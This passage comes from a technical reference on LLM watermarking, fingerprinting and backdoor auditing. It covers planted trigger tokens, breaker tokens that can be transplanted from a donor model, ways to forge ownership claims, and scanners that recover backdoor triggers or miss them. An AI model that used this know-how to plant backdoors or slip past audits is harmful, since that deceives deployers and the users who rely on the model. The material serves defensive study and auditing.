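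### The test behind a text watermark

In a red-green watermark, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at every step. The same word can be green after "the" and red after "a". The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. A bonus of 4, for example, multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*⁴, or about 55. If the green tokens had 25% of the probability before, they have about 95% after.

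The watermark is much weaker where the text is predictable. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99.9%. If "4" happens to be red, the bonus raises the combined probability of the green tokens from 0.1% to only about 5%, so the answer usually stays correct but carries little of the watermark. This is one reason code is hard to watermark. Piet and colleagues found that the best settings for ordinary prose noticeably reduced the quality of code.

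To test a text, the key holder works out which tokens were green at each position and counts how many the text contains. The test compares this share with the share expected by chance:

z = (green share − γ) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ) ÷ *n*)

Here γ is the green fraction of the vocabulary and *n* is the number of tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text with γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the test flags any text with 65 or more green tokens, its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags, is about 1%. Its true-positive rate is the share of marked texts it flags.

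A true-positive rate of 95% at a false-positive rate of 1% means that the test flags about 950 of every 1,000 marked texts and about 10 of every 1,000 unmarked ones. The probability that a flagged text is marked also depends on how common marked texts are. If 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 are marked, the test flags about 95 of them and about 99 of the 9,900 unmarked texts, so a flagged text is slightly more likely to be unmarked than marked.

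Longer texts make the test more reliable. In Piet and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, the red-green method needed a median of about 60 tokens at low temperatures to reach a false-positive rate of 2%. Paraphrasing the text with GPT-3.5 removed about half of the watermarks.

### A watermark that one token switches on

The score bonus works only if the owner controls the serving software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave that step out, so the preference for green tokens has to be in the weights. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained a model to have this preference on only one kind of text. They trained it to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model, with the green bonus added on the chosen kind of text and without it on all other text.

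The chosen text was French in most of their experiments. In one experiment, they instead added a special token to the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the model to write watermarked text whenever the token came first. The model then continued 1,000 news articles for 200 tokens each. With the token in the prompt, the test detected the watermark more than 95% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. Without it, the model produced almost no watermarked text.

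The special token is an input trigger that slightly raises the probability of some words. With 1,000 texts, the sampling error on the detection rate is only about 1.4 percentage points, but the result comes from a single small model.

The researchers also trained the model to use one token to start the watermark and another to end it. This mostly worked, but when the enclosed passage was marked, the text after the closing token was slightly marked too. With four tokens, each tied to a different key, average detection fell to 50%, and the detector for one key sometimes flagged text marked with another. Such a false match could support a claim against the wrong party, which is worse than a missed mark that only leaves an owner without evidence. Because all four keys were in one model, the experiment does not show that marks in separate models would interfere.

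For the French version, the owner asks a suspect service 1,000 questions in French and tests all the answers together, which can reveal a mark too weak to detect in a single answer. This costs about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices. If every answer runs to its limit of 200 tokens, the combined text has 200,000 tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, a green share of 25.3% would then be enough to detect the mark at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

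This probably explains why the mark was so hard to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues detected it in every run under 30 conditions, including further training on French conversations and a paraphraser designed to remove watermarks. Two earlier fingerprints that relied on fixed questions and answers failed on all three models when the researchers set half the weights to zero.

Such a sensitive test can easily produce a false positive from some other regularity in the text. If a text repeats a phrase 200 times and the phrase happens to be green, a simple count would include the same coincidence 200 times. The test therefore counts each combination of a token and its context only once. The claimed false-positive rate rests on this statistical reasoning. The experiments alone could not establish it, because they found no mark in only 15 runs, five on each of three unmarked models, and that result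 is consistent with a true rate as high as 20%.

### VertMark and marks in the vocabulary

*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks specialised models for medicine, finance and law without any training. The owner pairs eight important terms from the field with eight rare tokens. A program then overwrites each rare token's embedding row with a scaled copy of the paired term's row, plus random noise. This takes about 11 seconds. The method is very similar to the one Yang and colleagues used in 2021 to plant a backdoor in BERT.

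Suppose the owner of a medical model pairs "diabetes" with the rare word "quern". The marked model then treats "The patient has quern" nearly the same as "The patient has diabetes", while an unmarked model should treat them differently. The owner can therefore test a suspect service by sending it pairs of prompts that differ only in which of the two words they use and comparing the answers.

The owner chooses the terms, but a program picks the rare tokens. It combines the owner's name with a private secret, applies a digital signature and a hash function, and uses the result to select the tokens from a list. In a dispute, the owner can show where the tokens came from by repeating the calculation, which nobody can do without the secret.

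For models that write text, VertMark's score is the share of prompt pairs that get sufficiently similar answers. For models that assign labels, Cheng and colleagues had to allow for the fact that changing one word often leaves the label unchanged anyway. They therefore also tried a control word, which resembles the rare word in meaning or form but is not part of the mark:

score = (*b* − *a*) ÷ *b*

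Here *a* is the number of sentences whose label changes when the rare word replaces the term, and *b* is the number whose label differs between the rare word and the control word. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 50, the score is 90%.

Scores ranged from 80% to 94% across the 13 main tasks. The table gives the range for six of these tasks, three of each type, after changes to the model or its output.

| Change | Labelling tasks | Writing tasks | Damage to the model's ordinary performance |
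|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87–94% | 85–92% | Negligible |
| Storing each weight in 8 bits | 81–95% | 80–100% | Small |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 63–77% | 0% | Severe in most cases |
| Merging with another model | 50–70% | 55–79% | From almost none to severe |
| Paraphrasing the output with another model | Not tested | 63–85% | Not reported |

The zeros for 4-bit storage don't show whether the mark would survive a better 4-bit conversion, because two of the three writing models had stopped giving any correct answers. Cheng and colleagues describe the loss from paraphrasing as slight, but the financial model's score fell from 91% to 63%.

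VertMark's greatest weakness is its false-positive rate, which ranged from 0% to 22% per prompt pair, depending on the task. Testing many pairs helps, but less than it would if the pairs were independent. Each term appears in ten test sentences, and if an unmarked model happens to treat a rare word like its partner, it may do so in all ten.

An owner can also put the mark in the tokenizer. *Beyond Dataset Watermarking* (2024) describes how Zhang, Li and colleagues did this for models that summarise computer code. They changed the tokenizer's merging rules so that it encodes a distorted version of a rare name as one chosen token, where an unmarked tokenizer splits it into several. They report a verification rate of 100% with no false positives, and they credit the 2023 lexical backdoor attack as their inspiration. A positive result shows whose tokenizer a service is using, but the service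 could have combined that tokenizer with someone else's weights.

### A tag at the end of a fluent answer

A breaker token, whose planted vector becomes active only after a tokenizer transplant, can also leave a mark. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the base model wrote a coherent answer about North Sea gas and support for Scottish independence, and a breaker token added a short tag with a serial number near the end. An attacker could scan the output of publicly available services for the tag to find those that use the compromised vocabulary. The attacker could also use invisible characters for the tag, which only software would notice.

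Just before the tag, the model used ordinary tokens to credit the answer to Bard, a former Google chatbot that was not part of the experiments. A statement of origin in a model's output is weak evidence of where the text came from, even when nobody planted the statement.

| | Watermark token | VertMark | Breaker-token tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the token | Input trigger | Input trigger | Emitted token |
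| Change | Training adjusts the weights | Eight embedding rows overwritten | One token added to the donor |
| Sign of the mark | Too many green tokens | The model treats two different words alike | The tag itself |
| Published evidence | Over 95% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, on one model | Scores of 76–94% on 16 tasks, with false-positive rates of 0–22% | One example, with no rate |

The tag is the easiest of the three to notice and the weakest evidence of ownership. Anyone can type it, so finding it in a document shows nothing about the model. Finding the planted row in a model's weights is better evidence, but it shows only that the donor's vocabulary reached that model, not that the attacker made the base model. The attacker can read the base model's public weights but cannot change them.

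### From a mark to an owner

Suppose a developer finds her mark in a competitor's model and concludes that the competitor copied hers. Her conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The signal is present in the suspect model.
2. The signal would be unlikely in an unrelated model.
3. She fixed the signal and the test before she saw the suspect model.
4. The signal could have come only from her artifact.

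Coincidence, copying, forgery and shared ancestry threaten these premises in different ways.

**The signal is present.** A single match may be a coincidence, so the test needs enough prompts to rule out noise. A claimant could also forge the test record, so it is better for an independent person to send the prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a model continuing a watermarked passage writes slightly watermarked text itself, so the tester should use fresh prompts. A signal inherited from a shared ancestor model still counts, because it is present in the model being tested.

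**The signal would be unlikely in an unrelated model.** Suppose the developer has ten secret tests, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each of them independently. The probability of at least one match is 9.6%, so one match means little. There are 252 ways to choose five tests out of ten, so the probability of exactly five matches is:

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

Adding the probabilities of six to ten matches barely changes the total, so five or more matches would occur by coincidence about 2.4 times in 100 million. If the chance of a coincidental match on each test were 22%, the highest rate reported for VertMark, five or more would occur about 5% of the time.

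The result also depends heavily on the prompts being independent. If the ten prompts are so alike that a model matching one always matches the rest, the chance of five or more matches is 1%, about 400,000 times higher than if the prompts were independent. The 1% rate also applies only to unrelated models. A model with the same ancestor might match far more often, so the developer should also test other models from the same family.

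*FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer can falsely claim ownership of someone else's model. The developer designs a fingerprint that will also work on other people's models, registers it, and later presents a match in an independently trained model as evidence of ownership. The attack worked on three existing fingerprinting methods. Early registration does not prevent it, because the dishonest developer registers early too. *FIT-Print* defends against the attack by requiring the fingerprint to match a specific target signature.

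**The claimant chose the signal and the test beforehand.** If she runs 1,000 tests on an unrelated model, each with a 1% chance of a match, about ten will match by coincidence. If she then reports only those ten, her result will look perfect.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains how a claimant can cheat with even fewer tests. In its method, each question has two possible answers, one for 0 and one for 1, so a series of answers spells out the owner's code. A claimant who assigns the 0s and 1s after seeing the answers can make any model spell out any code. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates a similar trick against HuRef, which computes a fingerprint from a model's weights and a set of input tokens. Without changing Qwen1.5-7B's weights, the researchers chose tokens that made it look closely related to Llama2-7B, an unrelated model.

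*From Bits to Beliefs* addresses this problem with a cryptographic commitment. The owner computes a short code from the secret tests, their labels and a random value, and publishes the code with a date. Nobody can work out the tests from the code, and if the owner later substitutes different tests, they won't match it. In a dispute, the owner reveals the tests, and a verifier confirms that they match the code and that the code predates the suspect model's release. VertMark would need this step too, because an owner could otherwise keep trying private secrets until the resulting tokens happened to fit a competitor's model.

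A dated commitment also helps against a claimant who copies somebody else's fingerprint. *iSeal* (2025) warns that when a fingerprint consists of a model's natural features, anyone who can query the model can extract similar features and claim them. The date does not settle ownership when two companies build on the same open model, because one could register a quirk of that model as its own mark and then find it in the other's product.

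It is usually hardest to establish that the signal could have come only from the claimant's artifact, because a model can acquire a mark by learning from another model's output. When Cheng and colleagues trained a new model to imitate a marked medical model, the new model's VertMark score exceeded 70% after five rounds. The mark was therefore evidence of imitation, but not of copied weights.

An attacker can also forge a watermark by learning to imitate it from tens of thousands of marked outputs, as Piet and colleagues note. A thief who has the weights can add his own mark, which takes seconds with VertMark. The model then carries two genuine marks, and the earlier commitment is much better evidence than the mark itself. In VertMark's test with three owners, the wrong owner's tokens scored at most 24%, compared with at least 85% for the right owner's. Owners are therefore unlikely to confuse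 their marks by accident, but the test does not establish whose mark came first.

A real mark can still lead to a false accusation of copying when two models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer releases a marked model under a licence that allows commercial use, and two companies build on it. The mark in either company's model shows that it descends from the developer's model, which the licence permits, but it is not evidence that one company copied the other.

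Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use their method to mark someone else's model and then claim to own it. They argue that such a claim would fail in practice because proving ownership usually requires other evidence, such as records of the training data, computing logs or electricity bills. This is a reasonable answer for a court case, but it is less reassuring for a small developer who receives a threatening letter, or whose model a hosting site removes before anyone examines the evidence.

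### When a mark is protection and when it is tampering

The techniques for planting ownership marks and backdoors are so similar that you can't tell protection from tampering by the technique alone. Under the earlier definition, a mark is tampering until its owner discloses it. Disclosure is the most important condition, but not the only one.

Consent matters when someone marks a model they don't own. An owner who marks her own model before releasing it needs nobody's permission, though she should tell her users. The breaker-token tag ends up in a base model without the consent of its developer or user, and the attacker would still be imposing it on them even if he announced it later.

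Ordinary benchmarks can also understate the effect on output. VertMark's rare tokens each occur about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of the field's texts. With eight such tokens, a 20,000-token legal document would contain about 2 to 16 occurrences, and the model would misread each one as an unrelated legal term. A lawyer would want to know about these errors, but the benchmark scores hardly moved, probably because one misread word seldom changes an answer.

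In Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiments, the watermark lowers quality mostly for French speakers. Scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points. One published watermarked reply, about mending a tap, has the English word "little" in the middle of a French sentence. The model that wrote it has only a billion parameters, and its French is also poor without the watermark, so the watermark may not be the cause. The researchers warn that the method may degrade performance for some users even though the benchmarks show little harm.

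Marks also make it possible to track people. Someone with the key to a text watermark can search public writing for text from a particular model, including posts by people who never said they used one. Gloaguen and colleagues mention this privacy risk but do not consider it realistic at present. Mistakes would be common in such a search. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million unmarked posts.

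Other people may also be able to exploit a mark. Someone who discovered one of VertMark's word pairs could write a harmless-looking rare word that the model processes as a sensitive term, and a filter that checks only the text would not flag it. A watermark that only favours some words over others offers much less to exploit.

The main argument for secrecy is that a disclosed mark is easier to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues say that a thief who knew their mark appeared only in French could block all French questions, although this would make the service less useful. Secrecy also protects individual test prompts. In their experiments, GPT-5 mini recognised every prompt from an older fingerprint that used random strings, and a dishonest service could refuse to answer such prompts.

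However, users cannot assess a risk that nobody has told them about. A hospital cannot check whether its records contain a rare word that the model misreads, and a French company cannot decide whether a small loss of quality is acceptable.

An owner can disclose that a mark exists and how it works while keeping the key secret, which reduces the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. Cheng and colleagues tested VertMark against an attacker who knew the method but not the secret word pairs. When the attacker transformed the whole embedding table, the mark's scores in the medical and financial models were still 55% to 92%. Resetting the table reduced the scores to zero but ruined the models' ordinary performance. Publishing the method therefore seems to do the owner little harm, and a published commitment would record that a secret mark exists without helping anyone find it.

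A conflict remains when users need to know the secret itself. Telling French speakers that the watermark affects them also tells the thief, and telling the hospital which words to avoid reveals the fingerprint. As a compromise, the owner could reveal the details to an independent auditor, who would publish the measured effect on each language and type of document. If the effect is large enough to influence someone's choice of model, the users' interest in knowing about it should outweigh the owner's interest in keeping the mark hard to remove.

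## Finding a tampered token before deployment

Anyone deploying a model can first check it in stages. Comparing files is quick and takes little compute, and scanning the stored vectors does not require running the model. Testing the model's behaviour takes more compute but can reveal problems that the other two checks would miss. Recovering an unknown trigger is the hardest task, and researchers disagree about how far it is possible.

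### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one character, such as the "4" in the tokenizer's entry for ID 19, produces a completely different code. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the publisher's original, the two files are almost certainly identical. The deployer needs to get the original hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often also replace the hash beside it.

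A digital signature makes this easier. The publisher signs the release with a private key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing it. Under the model-signing standard from OpenSSF, an industry group for the security of open-source software, the publisher lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the whole list once. The list can include the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue this way. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models as an experimental feature, and tells users to check that a particular IBM identity made the signature.

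Signing the whole list of files is safer than signing each file separately. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another and every file would still pass, whereas a single signature for the list would make that combination fail verification.

These checks help only if people use them on every file. According to Divyanshu, security scans tend to look for malicious code, leaked passwords and altered weights, while few people verify the tokenizer's vocabulary. An attacker may also alter files after the download, so it is safer to verify them each time the software loads them. Checking at load time would still miss an attack on the server's memory, like that of Yan and colleagues.

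### Why a valid signature does not make a model safe

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key holder signed, but they may already have been harmful when they were signed. The signer could be the attacker, an honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or someone who made a mistake. For example, a signature on the original release of Llama 3 8B Instruct would have been valid even though the release had an incomplete stop list.

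Google (2023) makes the more modest claim that, with signing, a tampered model will either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. It also acknowledges that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. Traceability should deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it matters much less to someone who signs with a new account and then abandons it.

Breaker tokens are especially hard to catch with this kind of check. The attacker can publish and sign the donor model under their own name, so its signature is valid, and so is the base model's. The harmful row does not exist until the deployer carries out the transplant, which creates a new model with no official version to compare it with.

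### Comparing files with a trusted original

Many deployers use a model that somebody has fine-tuned or given extra tokens. Its file hashes will differ from those of the official release, but they won't show what changed, so the deployer has to compare the files' contents.

Comparing two tokenizers means listing every ID whose string differs, then checking for differences in the splitting rules, special tokens, stop IDs and chat template. A fine-tuned chat model may have a few new special tokens and a different template. But there is hardly any legitimate reason for fine-tuning to change the string of an existing ordinary token, so even one such change deserves an explanation.

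A common shortcut is to convert some text to IDs and back, and check that it is unchanged. This can miss a swap if the same tokenizer does both steps. In the earlier example, where somebody swapped the entries for the plus and minus signs, the tampered tokenizer converts "2 + 2" to the IDs for "2 − 2" and then back to "2 + 2". The deployer should instead create the IDs with the trusted tokenizer and decode them with the suspect one, which would give "2 − 2".

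Counting the vocabulary's entries is not enough to find a planted token. Liu and colleagues appended theirs to the end of the donor's vocabulary, where other researchers could easily see it, but they warn that a planted token need not enlarge the vocabulary. If the donor has a trusted official release, the deployer can compare each token's vectors with the originals. Otherwise, the deployer can only look for vectors that seem unusual.

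### Scanning the stored vectors

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced the best-known scanner of this kind, Magikarp, to find glitch tokens, the under-trained tokens described earlier. The paper uses the word "untrained" only for tokens when there is clear evidence that they never occurred in the training data. A developer can use Magikarp's results to improve a tokenizer or block the affected tokens from users' prompts.

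Training leaves traces in a token's vectors, and a token that missed most of the training may lack them. Its vector may have an unusually small norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), or may point in much the same direction as the vectors of tokens known to be unused. Magikarp, as Liu and colleagues ran it, flags a token in either case.

The toy vocabulary from the start of this reference shows how a row's norm can reveal tampering. The output rows for the full stop, " and" and "!" have norms between 1 and 1.41. The original EOS row has a norm of 1.12, while the altered one stands out with a norm of 2.69. But a row can score highly without having a large norm. If the EOS row had the same norm as the full stop's row and pointed in the same direction as the hidden state, its score would be 3.16, just above the full stop's 3.

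A scan can also measure how far a vector lies from the usual subspace, meaning the directions in which most of the model's vectors vary. If vectors had three entries and nearly all of them lay flat on a table, the scan would flag one that stuck up from it. In a real model, the "table" has hundreds of dimensions, and a program finds them by analysing many vectors. Liu and colleagues applied this test to their breaker tokens and found that the distances fell in the middle of the range for normal tokens.

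They also ran Magikarp on the planted tokens from 20 donor–base pairs. The criterion based on similarity to unused tokens missed all 20, and the one based on low norm flagged five, so 15 passed both. Even the five flags would have been of limited use, because the low-norm criterion always flags the 1% of tokens with the shortest vectors, even in an untampered model. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is 1,500 tokens.

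A threshold on a single statistic can miss a planted token whose vector has an ordinary value, and a threshold strict enough to catch that token will also flag many normal ones. Liu and colleagues prove this for the worst case. If an attacker can match the values found in 95% of normal tokens, a threshold that catches 90% of planted tokens must also flag at least 85% of normal ones. Combining several statistics helps only if the attacker can't match them all at once.

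Magikarp's developers built it to find accidental glitches, so its failure here is not a design fault. Later glitch-token scanners have the same purpose. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) studied 7,895 real glitch tokens and introduced a detector that looks for clusters of them among the embedding vectors. *GlitchProber* (2024) examines the model's internal activity as it processes each token, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods in 40% less time. Both could help a deployer rule out an accidental glitch, but a planted token may not resemble one, because somebody has deliberately chosen what it does.

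### Comparing behaviour before and after a change

A breaker token's vector may look ordinary in the donor, but after the transplant the token can do harm only if it appears in the base model's output. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the base model before and after the transplant. They suggest starting with a general test of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning, and postponing deployment if the results get significantly worse for any reason. However, a model can pass such a test and still emit a planted token in most of its answers, as the earlier perplexity and benchmark results showed.

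The next step is to calculate the SER of every token in the vocabulary before and after the change, using the same prompts and settings:

change in SER = SER after − SER before

Suppose a company adds tokens from a German donor model to an English base model. It collects 1,000 answers each from the original base, the modified base and the donor. It also gives the modified base a prompt containing only a space and reads the probability of each possible first token. All figures are invented.

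| Token | SER before | SER after | SER in donor | Probability after a nearly empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 96.8% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 2% |
| " however" | 22% | 18% | 20% | 0.1% |
| " but" | 41% | 45% | 43% | 0.1% |
| " Straße" | Not in vocabulary | 1.1% | 1.3% | Under 0.01% |
| ◆ | Not in vocabulary | 64% | 0% | 35% |
| EOS | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% | Under 0.01% |

The small shift from " however" to " but" is normal, because a harmless transplant tends to spread its effects thinly over synonyms and related words. " Straße", the German word for "street", is new to the base model, so any use of it counts as an increase. The donor uses it about as often as the base model does after the transplant, and an auditor who read the answers would presumably find it in those about German addresses.

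The ◆ token is the one to investigate because it appears in almost two thirds of the modified model's answers and in none of the donor's. An ordinary symbol would not appear that often without a reason. The token is also a likely first token even when the prompt has no content.

The SER in the EOS row is the share of answers that ended on their own. If it had fallen to 70%, 30% of the answers would have run to the length cap. The SER would not reveal early stopping, however, because an answer that stops after one sentence still contains an EOS token. The auditor therefore also has to compare answer lengths.

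With so many tokens, some will appear to change by chance. If the auditor tested 150,000 tokens separately and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the auditor would get about 150 false alarms. The auditor would do better to sort the tokens by the size of the change and examine the largest changes. The 64-point rise would be at or near the top of that list, while the four-point changes would get little attention.

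Liu and colleagues recommend the audit without reporting detection rates, but their attack results suggest it would work well on effective breaker tokens. In 13 of the 20 pairs, the token's SER reached at least 20% on one of three sets of prompts, while it stayed at or below 5% in the donor on all three. At an SER of 20%, the token has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 answers to suitable prompts.

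### Varying the prompts and the temperature

The nearly empty prompt works because it does little to make any particular subject more likely. A healthy model should respond with a common word or a typical opening. If a rare token has a high probability instead, its output row probably gives it a high score for almost any hidden state. The test also takes very little compute, because one run of the model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including those that sampling would hardly ever select. It would miss a tag whose probability rises only when an answer is complete.

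Other tests should cover the languages, subjects and lengths of text that users will ask for. Rewording a question also helps. Normal answers should keep mentioning the same subject after the rewording, but a token that stays likely when the subject changes too is suspicious.

Liu and colleagues also suggest repeating the test at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. A planted token with a 40% probability does not appear under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) if another token has 50%, but it appears often at a temperature of 1. If the suspect token remains among the most likely at every setting and on unrelated prompts, there is a strong case for quarantining the model.

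### A limit on how often a token can appear

The upper bound on SER from the section on measurement can serve as a rule for accepting or rejecting new tokens:

SER ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*\*)^*T* + δ*T*

The deployer runs the model on test prompts and rejects any new token whose probability is at least *q*\* at a share δ or more of the test positions. The deployer chooses both thresholds before the test.

The first part of the formula is the SER of a token whose probability is *q*\* at every step. The second part, δ*T*, accounts for exceptional steps, on the pessimistic assumption that the token appears at every one. If *q*\* and δ are both 0.0001, a token that passes should appear in at most about 5% of 256-token answers, as calculated earlier.

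The bound is much less useful for long answers. At Qwen3's maximum of 38,912 tokens, the same settings give a bound above 1, which is no limit. To bring it back to 5%, the deployer would have to set both *q*\* and δ to about 0.00000064. Smaller values of δ also need more testing. To be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.0001, a tester would need about 30,000 independent positions with no exceptions, and nearly five million to confirm that it is below 0.00000064.

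All of this assumes that the test prompts represent deployment. If high probabilities are rare in the test, they must be equally rare at every step of real answers, including steps that follow the model's own text. Suppose all the test prompts are in English, and a planted token has a 50% probability at every step of a Danish answer. The token passes the test with a supposed maximum SER of 5%, then appears in practically every answer a Danish user receives.

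A large and varied set of prompts can make the assumption reasonable for ordinary users, but it offers little protection against someone who knows an input trigger.

### Why these audits can miss an input trigger

An auditor has many chances to notice a breaker token that appears in many contexts, but can't notice an input trigger until someone includes it in a prompt. When Li and colleagues planted a fixed refusal message in four chat models, the average refusal rate was 83% to 92% with the trigger and 0.3% to 1.3% without it.

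An auditor would learn very little from comparing the models without the trigger. The untampered Mistral model produced the refusal message 0.1% of the time, and the tampered versions did so 0.3% of the time on average. The auditor would need almost 8,000 answers from each model to have a good chance of confirming a difference this small, and would still not know what the trigger was.

Counting output tokens may also fail here because the harmful answer can consist entirely of ordinary words, as a refusal does, without making any single token unusually common. The auditor would have to compare the meaning of whole answers.

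Trying every possible trigger is practical only if the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 22.5 billion ordered pairs, and many more sequences of three. A search for a longer trigger needs some way to narrow down the candidates.

### Recovering triggers from the model's own memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to do this without knowing either the trigger or the planted behaviour. They noticed that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, and that a model will often reproduce them if it has nothing else to answer. Their scanner works in four steps:

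1. It gives the model only the chat-template tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model makes up a message, which is often a copy of a poisoned training example. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of those strings before a few test questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
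4. It tries those ten with further questions and compares the answers with the model's normal ones.

The third step is to look for signs that a candidate has overridden the question. The model's layers use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. In the tampered models, the question's tokens drew unusually little information from the trigger's tokens, as if the model were processing the two separately. The trigger also concentrated the next-token probabilities on fewer tokens and made the model's usual answer less likely.

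To detect a planted fixed reply, the fourth step measures whether unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the boiling point of water?", now get similar answers. To detect a planted tendency to write insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether the candidate more than doubles the rate of security flaws.

The researchers tested 47 tampered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

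| Models tested | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered to give a fixed reply | 41 | 36 |
| Tampered to write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In the first step, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. The scanner missed five fixed-reply models and one code model. Three of the five had produced the trigger, but the third step chose pieces of the planted reply instead. For the other two and the code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner had selected.

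The scanner did not always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Such results are enough for a deployer deciding whether to use the model.

These results are impressive, but they cover only two backdoors. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, and the six code models shared another trigger. A different backdoor could be much harder to find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms among them is consistent with a true rate as high as 23%, and one harmless phrase came close to the threshold.

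The scanner needs the model's files, a fixed trigger, and a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on examples that the model has memorised. The researchers acknowledge that a trigger could instead depend on context, or that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

Detection methods that rely on memorised examples can't find several of the attacks in this reference. The Deadlock attack of Zhang and colleagues overwrites one embedding row, so the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce. Editing the tokenizer doesn't give the model any either. Comparing the files with a trusted original is a much better way to find both kinds of tampering.

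The scanner could also miss triggers that affect stopping. To avoid useless candidates, its third step penalises strings that make the model emit EOS at once or repeat a single token. A tester would expect these same effects from a trigger for early stopping or a simple loop. If such a trigger reached the fourth step, the identical answers might reveal it, but the scanner could easily have discarded it by then.

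### Does a defender need to know the objective?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They call a backdoor "good" if it preserves the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour, so that the model would pass a normal audit.

Backdoors are hard to find before deployment for two reasons. First, every language model has many behaviours that resemble backdoors. An instruction to reply in Spanish at the start of a prompt, for example, changes the output dramatically, so a search for any phrase with a large effect would find countless harmless examples. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find.

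*The Trigger in the Haystack* is good evidence against the second reason, at least for the kind of backdoor it tested. The models behaved normally without the trigger, but they had memorised it, and the scanner found it without being given the objective. If Hughes and colleagues replied that a good backdoor would not leak its training examples, their claim would become true by definition, and it would still be unclear whether real attackers can avoid leaving such traces.

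The first reason is harder to dismiss. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid many false alarms by testing only strings that the model keeps producing on its own, which probably would not include an instruction to reply in Spanish. Their search for these strings does not depend on the objective, but their verdict partly does, because the final step needs a definition of bad behaviour. They used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and say that other behaviours might need other scores.

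Knowing the objective is not enough either. Hughes and colleagues assumed the defender knew it, and searched for triggers that made six models comply with harmful requests or changed the sentiment of their answers. They tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from each vocabulary. In most of the models, the planted trigger for harmful compliance was highly effective, but so were many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The tampering seemed to make the models easier to manipulate in general.

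The researchers then tried to construct the trigger with a program that improves a prompt step by step. The program found other prompts that produced harmful answers, but it never found the planted trigger. A more complex method, which measures how strongly each token interferes with the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

This sets a higher standard than most deployers need. If dozens of tokens can make a model give harmful answers, the model is unfit for use, even if nobody identifies the one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues say it was easy to tell that something about their tampered models was "weird". The models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than those of cleanly fine-tuned models. But a deployer would rarely have a cleanly fine-tuned copy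 to compare with, and a change in a benchmark score does not show that anyone intended harm.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports similar experiments but concludes, more optimistically, that a defender with realistic access can recover triggers. It also says the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and leaves open how to recover a trigger that nobody can describe in a few tokens. By that standard, a single planted token is one of the easier cases.

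Other methods try to detect a backdoor without knowing its purpose. *BackFlush* (2026) relies on the finding that a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a tampered model learned new triggers with a lower initial error than a clean one, however many backdoors it already had. This approach calls for caution because ICLScan, an older method based on a similar idea, did poorly in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison. Even when given the exact planted reply, ICLScan detected only a third of the tampered Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner detected all of them.

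*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether backdoors with different triggers and purposes share an internal mechanism. If they do, a defender could look for that mechanism rather than check for each possible objective.

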